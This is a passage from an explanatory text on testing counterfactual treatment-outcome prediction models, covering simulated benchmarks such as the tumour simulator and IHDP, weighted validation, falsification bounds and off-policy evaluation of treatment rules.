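Everything in the square brackets multiplies the current volume. If b is 0.02, the first dose of chemotherapy removes 10% of the tumour, which is 10 cm³ for a 100 cm³ tumour but only 0.1 cm³ for a 1 cm³ tumour. A simulated patient dies when the tumour reaches about 1,150 cm³, the volume of a ball 13 cm across.

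Each day the simulator decides separately whether to give chemotherapy and radiotherapy, with the same probability for both:

p = σ(γ × (D − D_max/2) / D_max), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

D is the tumour's average diameter over the past 15 days, D_max is the maximum diameter, and γ is the "confounding strength" quoted in benchmark results. To test a network, researchers pause a patient's simulation on some day and resume it under several treatment plans, keeping the patient's sensitivities the same.

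### What the confounding setting changes

The formula gives these daily probabilities of each treatment:

| γ | Smallest tumours | A quarter of maximum diameter | Half of maximum diameter | Largest tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 44% | 50% | 62% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 7.6% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 50% | 99.995% |

Raising γ ties treatment more closely to tumour size. This strengthens confounding and reduces overlap, because fewer patients with large tumours go untreated and fewer with small tumours are treated. If a tumour stays at a quarter of the maximum diameter, the patient's chance of receiving chemotherapy five days running is about 1 in 700 at γ = 4 and about 1 in 400,000 at γ = 10. The usual training set has only 10,000 patients, each followed for at most 60 days.

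Positivity still holds in theory, because a logistic function never reaches zero, but a network at γ = 20 has almost no examples of some treatments to learn from. When its error rises with γ, the cause could be poor adjustment for confounding or a lack of examples. A developer can try to separate the two by simulating many more patients, which should reduce only the error caused by a lack of examples.

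The simulator also leaves out the main difficulties of real records. Treatment depends only on recorded tumour size, so there are no hidden confounders. Every patient has an exact measurement every day. Each recorded chemotherapy treatment is the same dose, and the patient always receives it. Good results are therefore evidence that a network can learn when its assumptions hold, but not that hospital records satisfy those assumptions.

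### Scoring well while ignoring treatment

Zmysłowski and colleagues ran 13 published models on the simulator at γ = 10 to forecast five days ahead. They added a baseline that repeats the last measured tumour volume whatever the treatment plan.

Many studies test networks with "sliding" plans, which give a single dose on one of the forecast days. With these plans, the simple forecast beat ten of the 13 models. Differences between the plans accounted for only 5.5% of the variation in final tumour volume. The researchers also used random plans, in which a coin flip decides each treatment every day. Differences between these plans accounted for 21.5% of the variation, and the simple forecast beat only two models.

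This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the published models, because Zmysłowski and colleagues reused training settings chosen for γ = 4 and shortened the training of some networks.

A low average error can be misleading even when treatment plans are random. The 10% of cases with the largest tumours accounted for 84% to 94% of each model's total squared error, so accuracy on the other cases barely affected the score. To examine treatment effects separately, the researchers forecast each patient's tumour volume under ten plans and subtracted the patient's average forecast from each one. They did the same with the true volumes, then compared the two sets of differences. A forecast that ignores treatment predicts no differences between plans, so its error equals the size of the true differences.

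At γ = 4, the value for which the settings were designed, the true differences between treatments were about 0.02 cm³ in the 60% of cases with the smallest tumours. All 13 published models had larger errors in these cases, from 0.18 to 4.7 cm³, so they predicted the effect of treatment less accurately than a forecast of no effect. Ten of the models did better than that forecast on the largest tumours, where the true differences were about 29 cm³ and their errors were 14 to 21 cm³. The networks had learned something about the effect of treatment, but mainly in the cases where errors added most to the training loss.

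The network that scored best in the study was designed around the simulator. It predicts each tumour volume as a multiple of the last measured one, much as the simulator's growth equation does. Versions that added an amount instead did worse. This advantage may disappear with real tumours, which need not follow the equation.

The choice of test plans can determine whether error appears to rise or fall as the prediction horizon lengthens. In Melnychuk and colleagues' results at γ = 4, the Causal Transformer's error rose from 1.01% at two steps to 1.29% at six with sliding plans, but fell from 1.06% to 0.93% with random ones. Random plans include more treatment, which shrinks the tumours and leaves less volume to misjudge. The percentages are fractions of the lethal volume, so an error of 1% is 11.5 cm³, the size of a ball nearly 3 cm across.

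Studies also calculate the error differently. According to Melnychuk and colleagues, two earlier studies included forecasts of the patient's recorded past in the score, which favours networks that are good at ordinary prediction. Zmysłowski and colleagues could not tell from Huang and colleagues' paper which test plans the study had used or how it had scaled the errors. Such differences could explain why the errors Huang and colleagues reported for the Causal Transformer differ so much from those Hess and colleagues reported.

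### Real vital signs, invented treatments

The semi-synthetic intensive care benchmark starts from MIMIC-III, a database of real intensive care stays. Melnychuk and colleagues selected 1,000 patients who had stayed at least 20 hours and used hourly values of 25 vital signs, and each patient's age, gender and ethnicity.

The researchers then generated an untreated outcome for each patient by combining a general trend (steep decline, mild decline or stable), a random curve unique to the patient, a random function of some of the vital signs, and a little noise. Next they simulated three treatments. A patient's probability of receiving each one depended on recent outcomes and some of the vital signs. Each treatment changed the outcome most just after the patient received it, and the effect faded with the square of the elapsed time. The researchers added these effects to the untreated outcome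 to get the final one, so they could calculate the final outcome for any treatment plan.

This benchmark is a harder forecasting task than the tumour simulator because its 25 vital signs have the complexity of real data. But the invented treatments never change those vital signs, so treatment affects later decisions only through the simulated outcome. A real blood pressure drug can alter many of the measurements that guide the next dose. The benchmark is therefore a limited test of adjustment for time-varying confounding.

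The formula also multiplies each treatment's effect by the patient's probability of receiving it, so someone with a 5% chance of treatment benefits a tenth as much as someone with a 50% chance. A network trained on few treated patients of a certain kind will therefore be nearly right if it predicts almost no effect for them. In a real hospital, a treatment that doctors rarely give to such patients might still work very well.

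As in the tumour simulator, there are no hidden confounders and the treatments are perfectly defined. The researchers filled gaps in the vital signs with earlier values, or with later ones where necessary, so the benchmark does not test how well the networks handle irregular monitoring. Filling a gap with a later value also gives a network information that a doctor would not have had at the time.

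### Benchmarks that favour one kind of algorithm

Simulated benchmarks for a single treatment decision have similar problems. The most popular is based on the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a trial of specialist child care for premature babies with low birth weight. The benchmark combines real data on 747 children with simulated outcomes. To create confounding, its designer removed the treated children whose mothers were not white, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated.

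On this benchmark, a neural network called TARNet had a published average error of 0.88, against 3.8 for a causal forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, investigated why. The simulated outcomes follow these formulas:

without treatment: exp((x + A)β)

with treatment: xβ − ω

Here x is the child's characteristics, β is a set of random weights, and A and ω are offsets. The first formula produces a curve that becomes very steep for some children, and decision trees cannot extrapolate along it. The causal forest also estimates the treatment effect directly, whereas TARNet predicts both outcomes and subtracts one from the other. Direct estimation works best when the effect is simpler than the outcomes, which is not the case here.

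The benchmark consists of many simulated datasets with different random weights. Across 100 of them, the standard deviation of the treatment effect between children ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. The datasets with the widest spread dominate the average error, but they are the least realistic. They include large harms to some children, which are inconsistent with the original trial. In datasets with a small spread, the forests did better than the neural networks.

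Curth and colleagues then changed only the formula for the treated outcome, adding the untreated outcome to it. This made the treatment effect a simple linear function, and the causal forest became the most accurate of the methods compared.

Another benchmark had the opposite bias. In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) examined three of the 77 settings from a 2016 competition at the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC) and found that forests beat neural networks. The organisers had converted 27 counts into yes-or-no variables before generating the outcomes, which suits decision trees because they split patients at thresholds. When Curth and van der Schaar gave both methods the converted variables, the neural network improved substantially and the forest's performance did not change.

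### Should researchers rely on simulation?

Gentzel, Garant and Jensen argued in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019) that causal models should be tested against the results of real interventions. They surveyed 111 computer science papers on causal modelling. Of the 91 that included any evaluation, 74 used synthetic data, and only six compared estimated effects with the results of real interventions. They objected to synthetic data mainly because researchers tend to build the assumptions of their own methods into it and can include only influences they already know about.

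Some researchers recommend supplementing simulated benchmarks with tests on real systems in which every outcome can be measured. For example, they run the same query on a database program under every configuration and record how long each run takes. To imitate confounded records, they keep the result from only one configuration per query, chosen partly by the query's features. They then check whether a method trained on these records can predict the full results. In some of their systems, three algorithms ranked differently on real data than on synthetic data generated to resemble it.

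That is good evidence against trusting rankings from simulators, but it does not show that data from software can replace data from patients. Gentzel and colleagues deliberately chose processes without feedback, so their data cannot be used to test whether a method handles confounders changed by earlier treatment.

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that synthetic experiments are necessary but that researchers usually do them badly. Only a simulation provides the true counterfactual outcomes and lets a researcher vary one condition at a time. They also doubt that basing simulated data on real data solves the problem. They tested RealCause, a program that learns from a dataset and generates similar ones with known effects. On one IHDP dataset with a true average effect of 4.02, they reproduced its published error of 0.17. Repeating the process with 20 random starting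 points gave an average error of 0.38 and a maximum of 1.77. On other IHDP datasets, the error was as high as 9.45.

They recommend publishing every design choice, beginning with simple simulations, adding one complication at a time, and testing methods in cases where their assumptions fail. They accept that no simulation can include unknown influences, and Gentzel and colleagues do not want to abandon synthetic data. The disagreement is mostly about which kind of test researchers should improve first.

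For a clinical predictor, simulation is most useful for ruling methods out. If a network forecasts poorly when the simulated data contain every confounder and plenty of examples, it is unlikely to do better in a hospital.

### CausalProfiler

*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) applies some of these recommendations in a program that generates benchmarks at random. A researcher specifies a range of conditions, such as the number of variables, how they influence one another, how many are hidden and how much data is available. The program then draws causal models from that range, generates data from each, and calculates the true effects by simulating the interventions.

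They used it to compare how well four neural methods estimate average treatment effects. For each set of conditions, they generated 500 causal models and asked five questions about each. The table shows mean squared errors for two kinds of causal model, one in which variables affect each other linearly and one in which small neural networks determine the effects.

| Method | Linear: average error | Linear: largest error | Neural: average error | Neural: largest error |
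|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCM | 0.153 | 33.98 | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| VACA | 0.421 | 2.38 | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| NCM | 0.462 | 9.61 | 0.011 | 0.148 |
| CausalNF | 0.463 | 9.61 | 0.016 | 0.121 |

DCM had the lowest average error with linear effects and the highest with neural ones. Even with linear effects, a few of its errors were enormous. VACA failed to produce a usable answer in 53% of linear cases, so its average error covers only the other 47%. CausalNF, which its developers designed for continuous data, failed every time in a separate test with 20 to 30 yes-or-no variables.

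Panayiotou and colleagues present these results as a demonstration, not a general ranking. The program can produce a far wider variety of cases than a fixed benchmark, but it does not sample all kinds equally, so average results still depend on the chosen conditions. It does not yet support measurement errors or time series, so it cannot yet replace the tumour and intensive care simulators for testing forecasts of treatment over time.

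### What to check in a benchmark table

A reader should first check who wrote the simulator and whether its equations resemble the proposed method. Results are more convincing when other researchers wrote the simulator and the method also does well on a simulator that does not suit it. The paper should report the treatment plans, how the errors were scaled and, for the tumour simulator, the value of γ.

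The results also depend on which assumptions the researchers deliberately broke. In the tumour simulator, they could make treatment depend on an unrecorded frailty score, delete measurements from days when the patient seemed well, or use one label for two different doses. Making these changes one at a time shows how quickly each one makes the forecasts worse.

The table should include a forecast that ignores treatment, alongside a linear model and the unadjusted network. Curth and colleagues recommend comparisons that change one thing at a time, such as two ways of estimating effects with the same kind of network. The comparison should also be fair to the baselines. In Zmysłowski and colleagues' comparison, the linear marginal structural model received only the last two tumour volumes and the treatment totals, although treatment depended on the past 15 days. Its poor score may be partly due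 to the missing history.

Finally, it matters how much the results vary between simulated datasets and how often each method failed. With random plans, six of the models that Zmysłowski and colleagues tested had average errors between 2.9% and 3.3%, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points over ten datasets. The ranking of these six models is not very informative without a comparison on each dataset. A method that has the lowest average error because of two unusual datasets is a poor choice for patients who resemble those in the other eight.

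## Measuring prediction accuracy without randomised data

Simulated patients can show that a method works in principle. To check whether a finished model is accurate for real patients, developers have to use records that contain only one outcome per patient, even though the model predicts an outcome under every treatment strategy. They usually compare each patient's factual outcome with the model's prediction under the treatment the patient actually received, but a model can do well on this test and still lead to harmful treatment advice.

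Van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven give an example with simulated data in *ipeval*, their guide to a software package for validating such models. A treatment lowers risk, but doctors mostly give it to sicker patients. Two models predict the outcome from treatment and one other characteristic, but only one adjusts for how ill patients were, using inverse probability weighting. The unadjusted model predicts a higher risk with treatment than without, so a doctor who followed it would treat nobody.

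The table compares the models on two measures. The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events divided by the number the model predicted, so 1 is ideal. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for no event), so lower is better.

| Outcomes used for the test | Unadjusted model: ratio | Unadjusted model: Brier | Adjusted model: ratio | Adjusted model: Brier |
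|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.997 | 0.197 | 0.977 | 0.208 |
| Estimated outcomes if nobody were treated | 1.25 | 0.208 | 1.01 | 0.194 |
| Estimated outcomes if everybody were treated | 0.806 | 0.208 | 0.967 | 0.196 |

The unadjusted model predicts recorded outcomes more accurately because the treatment a patient received indicates something about how ill they were. That information helps when doctors choose treatments as they did in the data, but it is lost once the model's predictions are used to choose who gets treated. The ranking reverses in the other two rows, which use the weighting described below.

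As in the study of HIV in US veterans, the c-statistic would not have revealed the problem. Both models had a c-statistic of 0.755 when no patients were treated and 0.760 when all were, because with treatment the same for everyone, both ranked patients by the one remaining characteristic.

Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, states an assumption that the usual test leaves out: a model's accuracy under the treatment received carries over to another treatment only up to an "extrapolation penalty", which nobody can fully measure. Laudy suggests looking for this penalty by comparing the model's errors in treated and untreated patients. This can detect a model that has learned one treatment better than the other, but the unadjusted model above would pass, because a logistic regression with a term for treatment reproduces the average recorded risk in both groups, however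 strong the confounding.

### Why the followers are the wrong test group

Keogh and Van Geloven show that selection bias affects the "subset approach", which compares the model's predictions under one strategy with outcomes in the patients who followed that strategy.

In the earlier two-visit example, the risk of death would be 19% if everyone took both courses of the drug. Among the 380 patients who did take both, 28.9% died, because doctors mostly reserved the second course for severe cases. A perfect model predicts 19%, so its observed-to-expected ratio among these patients is 28.9/19, or 1.52, and it appears to underestimate deaths by a third. Weighting these patients to restore the original mix of severe and mild illness brings the observed risk back to 19% and the ratio to 1.0.

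| Predicted risk with both courses | Followers only: ratio | Followers only: Brier | Weighted: ratio | Weighted: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (correct) | 1.52 | 0.216 | 1.00 | 0.154 |
| 28.9% (unadjusted) | 1.00 | 0.206 | 0.66 | 0.164 |

For patients who took neither course, the correct prediction looks too high instead. It is 38%, but 28.2% of them died, a ratio of 0.74. A developer who trusted these ratios and recalibrated the model would change its predictions from 19% and 38% to 28.9% and 28.2%. The recalibrated model would show no benefit from a drug that halves the risk of death.

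### Censoring, weighting and scoring

Keogh and Van Geloven adjust the validation data to imitate a dataset in which everyone followed the treatment strategy. The data must include the model's predictors, the dates when treatment started and stopped, and every confounder, including those that change over time. They cite a review of 13 studies of prediction under interventions, none of which had assessed how well a model would perform if everyone followed a given strategy.

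The developer first calculates a prediction under the strategy for every patient, whatever treatment each one later received. The developer then ends each patient's follow-up when they leave the strategy, which may be on the first day. This is called artificial censoring. What happens to the patient before that point is valid evidence about the strategy.

The patients who remain are a selected group, so the developer applies the inverse probability weights described earlier. At any time, a patient's weight accounts for the treatment decisions up to that point and, where necessary, dropout from the records. Keogh and Van Geloven stress that the treatment probabilities must be estimated from the validation data, because doctors there may prescribe differently from those in the training data.

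To check calibration, the developer estimates the proportion of patients who would have had the event by the horizon τ if all had followed the strategy. A weighted Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard survival estimate when follow-up ends early for some people, gives this proportion. Then

observed-to-expected ratio = estimated proportion with the event / average predicted risk.

Repeating the comparison within ten groups of increasing predicted risk shows whether predictions are wrong at the extremes even when they are right on average.

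Discrimination is measured by the c-index, a version of the c-statistic for events that happen at different times:

C(τ) = Pr[Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ and Tᵢ ≤ τ].

R is the predicted risk and T is the time of the event under the strategy. The developer can compare two patients if one has the event by τ while the other is still being followed and has not had it. The estimate is the weighted share of these pairs in which the patient with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk. Each pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights at the time of that event.

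The Brier score combines both kinds of error:

BS(τ) = (1/n) Σ Wᵢ × (Dᵢ − Rᵢ)²,

where D is 1 if the patient had the event by τ and 0 otherwise. W is the weight at the time of the event, or at τ for patients who reached it without one. Patients censored earlier get a weight of zero, and others stand in for them. Because the size of a Brier score depends on how common the event is, researchers often report a scaled version, 1 − BS/BS₀. BS₀ is the score for giving everyone the average risk, so a scaled score of 0% means the model is no better than that, and 100% means it is perfect.

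### When the simulations broke the rules

Keogh and Van Geloven tested the procedure on simulated records in which treatment depended on the patient's changing state. For each treatment strategy, they also simulated a "perfect" validation dataset in which everyone followed that strategy, so they knew the correct results.

When the model was correct, the weighted measures agreed with the perfect data. The subset approach wrongly showed poor calibration for untreated patients and gave a negative scaled Brier score, which would mean the model was worse than predicting the average. In another scenario, the model came from a population with higher underlying risk, so its predictions were too high. The weighted measures showed this, but the subset approach gave the untreated predictions a positive scaled Brier score, which made the poor model look good.

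In a third scenario, a baseline measurement entered into the model contained errors, which made high predictions too high and low predictions too low. The average prediction was still right, so the observed-to-expected ratio stayed around 1, and the problem was visible only in the ten-group comparison, the c-index and the Brier score. The observed-to-expected ratio alone is therefore not enough to validate a model.

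Further scenarios violated the causal assumptions to varying degrees. The weighted measures were then biased, modestly for discrimination but more seriously for calibration in some cases. They were still less biased than the subset approach in 58 of 64 comparisons, which is a good reason to prefer weighting, but the subset approach is a poor benchmark. The size of the bias in real records depends on violations that analysts cannot observe.

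### The liver transplant models

Keogh and Van Geloven then applied the procedure to their models of the three-year risk of death or removal from the US liver waiting list. They used 70% of the data on the 43,190 candidates to develop the models and 30% to validate them.

| Measure | No transplant | Transplant now |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.983 | 1.060 |
| c-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |
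| Area under the curve at three years | 0.781 | 0.552 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 12.0% |

Average predictions were good under both strategies. With mean predicted risks of 54.1% and 11.7%, the ratios correspond to errors of less than one percentage point. The model was fairly good at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant, but little better than chance at ranking them by their risk after one.

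The scaled Brier scores seem too high given the other results. A well-calibrated model that scores 66.8% must have an area under the curve (the c-statistic for the outcome at three years) of at least 0.83, and one that scores 12.0% must have at least 0.56. Both estimates were below these minimums, so the weights or the estimate of BS₀ may have inflated the scores, and the c-indices seem more reliable.

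For allocation, the models therefore give some information about urgency but very little about which patients gain most from a liver. Predicted risks after transplant covered a narrow range, so ranking candidates by predicted benefit would give almost the same order as ranking them by predicted risk without a transplant. Suppose two candidates have predicted risks of 80% and 50% without a transplant, and both have a predicted risk of 12% with one. The predicted benefits are 68 and 38 percentage points, so the first candidate gets the liver. If that candidate's true risk after a transplant were 45%, the benefit would be only 35 points, and the second candidate should have received the liver.

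A low c-index does not prove that the transplant model is badly built. If all the candidates who receive livers face similar risks, even a perfect model could not rank them well. Surgeons may already have turned down those most likely to die, and the outcome may depend heavily on the donated organ. In that case, the average of 11.7% would be a reasonable prediction for patients like those who receive transplants now, but not a reliable one for a candidate whom surgeons would normally refuse.

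The strategies also differ slightly from the decision doctors face. "No transplant" means never receiving one, but a candidate who misses today's liver may get another next month. The difference between the two predictions therefore overstates the effect of receiving a particular organ. Even with better predictions, these measures would assess only one strategy at a time, so judging a whole set of recommendations would take a further calculation.

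### Other ways to estimate the same error

Weighting discards the outcomes of patients who leave the strategy and can depend heavily on a few who stay. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) describes two alternatives for a single treatment decision, and proves that weighting and both alternatives can measure a model's accuracy even if the model is wrong. The model may use fewer variables than the validation, so a simple bedside score can be tested while adjusting for many confounders.

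An alternative to weighting is to model the expected squared error for each kind of patient, using those who received treatment a, and then average it over all patients. In the two-visit example, the expected squared error of a 19% prediction is 0.284 for severely ill patients and 0.098 for mildly ill ones. If everyone took the first course, 30% would be severely ill and 70% mildly ill, so the average is 0.154, the same as with weighting.

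The other alternative is a doubly robust estimator like those described earlier, with the squared error in place of the outcome. Only one of its two models, the model of the errors or the model of treatment, has to be right.

Boyer and colleagues checked this in simulations where the true Brier score was 0.211. When the treatment model was wrong, weighting estimated the score as 0.221 and the doubly robust method as 0.212. When the outcome model was wrong, the direct method estimated it as 0.217 and the doubly robust method as 0.211. Weighting generally had the largest random error and the direct method the smallest.

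They then compared two models of the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke without statins, using data from 4,149 people in a US cohort. One was an ordinary logistic regression, and the other used weights to account for people who started statins during follow-up.

| Method of estimating squared error | Ordinary model | Weighted model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, no correction | 0.069 | 0.072 |
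| Direct model of errors | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 |

The ordinary model has the lower uncorrected error, but the weighted model has the lower error on all three corrected estimates. A developer who used uncorrected errors to choose between models, or to tune a network's settings by cross-validation, could therefore make the wrong choice. The size of the correction is less certain. The three corrected estimates should differ only by chance, and Boyer and colleagues take the gaps between them as a sign that at least one of the supporting models was wrong. The two prediction models also differ by less than one standard error on each corrected measure, although the comparison is more precise than it looks because both were scored on the same people.

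Boyer and colleagues extend the theory to treatments that change over time, but they leave doubly robust versions of the c-statistic and the calibration curve to future work. Keogh and Van Geloven also call doubly robust methods for survival times a priority. The released guide to ipeval covers single decisions, but van Egeraat and colleagues have a development version that also handles sequences of decisions.

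These tools still need records of which treatments patients received and why, and adding more patients does not make up for missing information. Sperrin and colleagues point out that most routine records do not show who has changed their diet or exercise habits, so a developer cannot tell which patients followed such a strategy. Keogh and Van Geloven advise validating only strategies that a sufficiently large group followed, and they say nobody has yet worked out how large a validation dataset must be.

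### How a hidden confounder passes the test

Every method described so far assumes that the validation records contain all the confounders. Training the model required the same assumption, so these methods cannot detect that it was false.

Suppose the records in the two-visit example do not include severity. The trained model predicts a 28.9% risk of death for patients who take both courses. The treatment model used in validation also lacks severity, so it gives every patient who took both courses the same weight, and the "observed" risk is also 28.9%. The ratio of observed to predicted risk is therefore a perfect 1.0, even though the model is wrong. The developer would reject a correct model that predicted 19%, because its ratio would be 1.52.

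Data from another hospital may not expose the error. If doctors there respond to the same unrecorded signs in the same way, the bias will reappear. If their habits differ, a discrepancy is more likely, but the developer could easily mistake it for a difference between the two hospitals' patients.

A trial can provide a second estimate of the model's error. In *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models*, Voter, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025) use a trial to learn how the error depends on patient characteristics, then average the expected error over the patients in routine records. Instead of assuming no hidden confounding, this method assumes that recorded characteristics account for the relevant differences between trial participants and other patients. In their simulations, a hidden confounder biased only the estimate from records, and unrecorded differences between the populations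 biased only the estimate from the trial. When both problems were present, both estimates made the model look more accurate than it was, so agreement between the estimates supports them but does not prove them correct.

They also tried this on 1,686 people from a study of heart bypass surgery, in which patients who declined to be randomised could join an observational group. The two estimates of a model's Brier score were close for surgery and slightly further apart for medication alone. Voter and colleagues say a possible reason is that the study did not record earlier operations on the aorta or peripheral arteries.

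### Rejecting a model without knowing the confounders

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, start from the standard result that if some patients did not follow a strategy, even an infinite number of records cannot establish what would have happened had everyone followed it, unless we add assumptions. Records alone therefore cannot establish that a model is correct, but they can sometimes show that it is wrong, whatever the doctors knew and did not record.

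The method uses bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. If a share p of patients followed the strategy, the average outcome with everyone following it must lie between

p × average among followers + (1 − p) × lowest possible outcome

and

p × average among followers + (1 − p) × highest possible outcome.

In the two-visit example, 380 of 2,000 patients took both courses and 110 of them died. If none of the other 1,620 would have died had they taken both courses, the overall risk would be 5.5%. If all of them would have died, it would be 86.5%. Apart from sampling error, a model that predicts an average risk outside this range, such as 3% or 90%, must be wrong, but these data can't rule out any average within it.

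The bounds span a fraction 1 − p of all possible values, so they are useful only where most patients followed the strategy. A prediction could instead be made at the second visit, for severely ill patients who have taken the first course. Of these 300 patients, 240 continued, and 96 of those 240 died. The risk of death if all 300 continued must be between 32% and 52%.

Cornish and colleagues extend Manski's bounds to groups defined partly by what happens during treatment, such as patients whose blood pressure stays low for the first two hours. A patient who leaves the treatment strategy being studied early counts as a member if she fits the description up to that point. Defining groups this way lets the researchers look for situations in which doctors usually chose that treatment, where the bounds are narrow. They then run the model from real patients' starting states and calculate its average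 prediction for the group. They reject the model if the confidence interval for that average lies entirely outside the bounds, after allowing for sampling error in the bounds.

They used this to test the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, on 11,677 intensive care patients with sepsis. They used 5% of the patients to choose what to test and the rest to run the tests. The simulations covered four hours of treatment with fluids and blood pressure drugs. Across 14 measurements, they tested 1,442 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests. Each hypothesis was either that an average prediction was not too high or that it was not too low.

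| Measurement | Hypotheses | Rejected with the new bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |

The simulator's chloride and skin temperature values were too low, and its sodium values were too high. A developer can use these results to decide what to fix first, and a doctor can use them to decide which outputs to distrust. Manski's original bounds, which cannot use what happens during treatment, led to only one rejection for chloride and none for potassium.

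Comparing the simulator's values directly with those of patients who received the simulated treatment would have been misleading. In two examples for bicarbonate, the bounds rejected the simulator in the case where its values were closer to the recorded ones. Its values were further off in the other case, but hidden confounding could have explained the whole gap.

### What the bounds cannot catch

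These bounds have a serious weakness for models trained on records. The average outcome among the followers always lies within them, because assuming that everyone else would have had the same average gives exactly that value. A model that reproduces the followers' outcomes therefore cannot fail the test, except by chance, however confounded those outcomes are. In the two-visit example, both the unadjusted prediction of 28.9% and the correct one of 19% fall within the bounds. Pulse was better suited to this test because its developers built it from knowledge of physiology and checked it against the medical literature and expert opinion, so its predictions did not have to match these patients' outcomes.

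The test applies to group averages, so a model could pass for a group while being wrong about most of its members. Cornish and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no useful bounds generally exist for patients defined by exact values of continuous measurements taken during treatment. The test also requires the outcome to have a lowest and highest value. For measurements such as sodium, the researchers replaced values outside the middle 60% of the recorded range with the nearest limit, so the test would miss errors confined to the extremes. They report that the results were fairly stable when they varied the lower limit.

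A falsification test can fail to reject a model simply because the group was small or few patients followed the strategy. Farzi and colleagues would count the test as passed only if it had enough statistical power to find a contradiction, and even then would not treat a pass as positive evidence that the model is right. A rejection is more informative, but it applies only to the population and period in the data, so the developer has to repeat the test if patients or care change.

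A developer can narrow the bounds by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden factors influence treatment, as in the sensitivity models described earlier. The test might then reject a confounded model that reproduces the records, but only if the limit is tight enough for the bounds to exclude the followers' average. Such a rejection would be only as credible as the assumed limit.

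## Estimating whether following the model would have helped patients

A doctor who follows a counterfactual outcome predictor chooses the treatment with the best predicted outcome. The predictions therefore imply a treatment rule:

d(h) = the treatment with the lowest predicted risk for a patient with history h.

The value of the rule is V(d) = E[Y(d)], the average outcome if every patient received the treatment it recommends. Predictions can be right on average under each treatment and still lead to poor choices, as they could for the two liver candidates in the previous section. Developers therefore have to estimate the rule's value separately.

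Much of the work on such rules comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. In medicine the reward is usually survival, and the program learns from past patients' records because it cannot experiment on patients.

### Why the best prediction is usually too good

Suppose two treatments both carry a 20% risk of death. A model's prediction for each is equally likely to be 15% or 25%, independently of the other, so its predictions are right on average. The lower prediction is 15% three times in four and 25% otherwise, an average of 17.5%. Choosing the treatment with the lower prediction would therefore appear to save 2.5 lives per 100 patients, although the choice makes no difference. With 25 such treatments, the lowest prediction would almost always be 15%, and the apparent benefit would grow to about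 5 lives per 100 patients.

Predictions are usually less accurate for treatments that few patients received, and this can make a rule that chooses the treatment with the lowest predicted risk harmful. Suppose a common treatment has a 20% risk of death, which the model predicts exactly. A rare one has a 24% risk, but the model is equally likely to predict 14% or 34%. The rule therefore chooses the rare treatment half the time, when its predicted risk is 14%. The average predicted risk under the rule is 17%, but the true average is 22%. Compared with giving everyone the common treatment, the rule appears to lower mortality by 3 percentage points but actually raises it by 2.

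Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, ran into this problem with records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis. Their algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients because doctors had treated most such patients aggressively and many had died, while minimal treatment had almost no record of failure. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes the same danger, in which common treatments for very ill patients have consistently poor results and rarer ones have high but noisy estimates.

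The model's own estimate of its rule's value was also not credible. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100 and discounted later outcomes, so a value of about 50 would mean that no patient died. The model's estimate was about 70, which would require zero deaths and much shorter stays in intensive care.

Developers can reduce this bias by using one group of patients to choose the rule and another to estimate its value. If they then compare many rules in the second group and report the best result, the bias returns, and they need a third group to estimate the value of the rule they chose.

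### Off-policy evaluation

Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule a "policy", and use the term off-policy evaluation for estimating its value from records of decisions made some other way. The basic method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight

w = Π (probability that the rule would choose the recorded treatment / probability that doctors would choose it),

where the product covers all the patient's treatment decisions. If R is the patient's outcome and N the number of patients, the estimated value is

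V = (1/N) × Σ w × R.

For a rule that always makes the same recommendation for the same history, the numerator is 1 when the doctor's choice matched the recommendation and 0 otherwise. This method is the same as inverse probability weighting, so it needs the same assumptions.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ w × R / Σ w.

Dividing by the total weight adds some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes. When Gottesman and colleagues used versions without this division, the estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range. But the division also hides the warning sign of poor overlap described earlier, which is that the weights add up to less than N.

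Doubly robust versions use the same formula as in the earlier section on adjustment, except that the outcome model now predicts what happens if care follows the rule from each decision onward. When few patients followed the rule, there is little data to correct this model, and the estimate retains the model's errors. In the sepsis data, a weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned rule over the doctors, but a weighted method without an outcome model showed no advantage.

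### Ten patients out of 10,000

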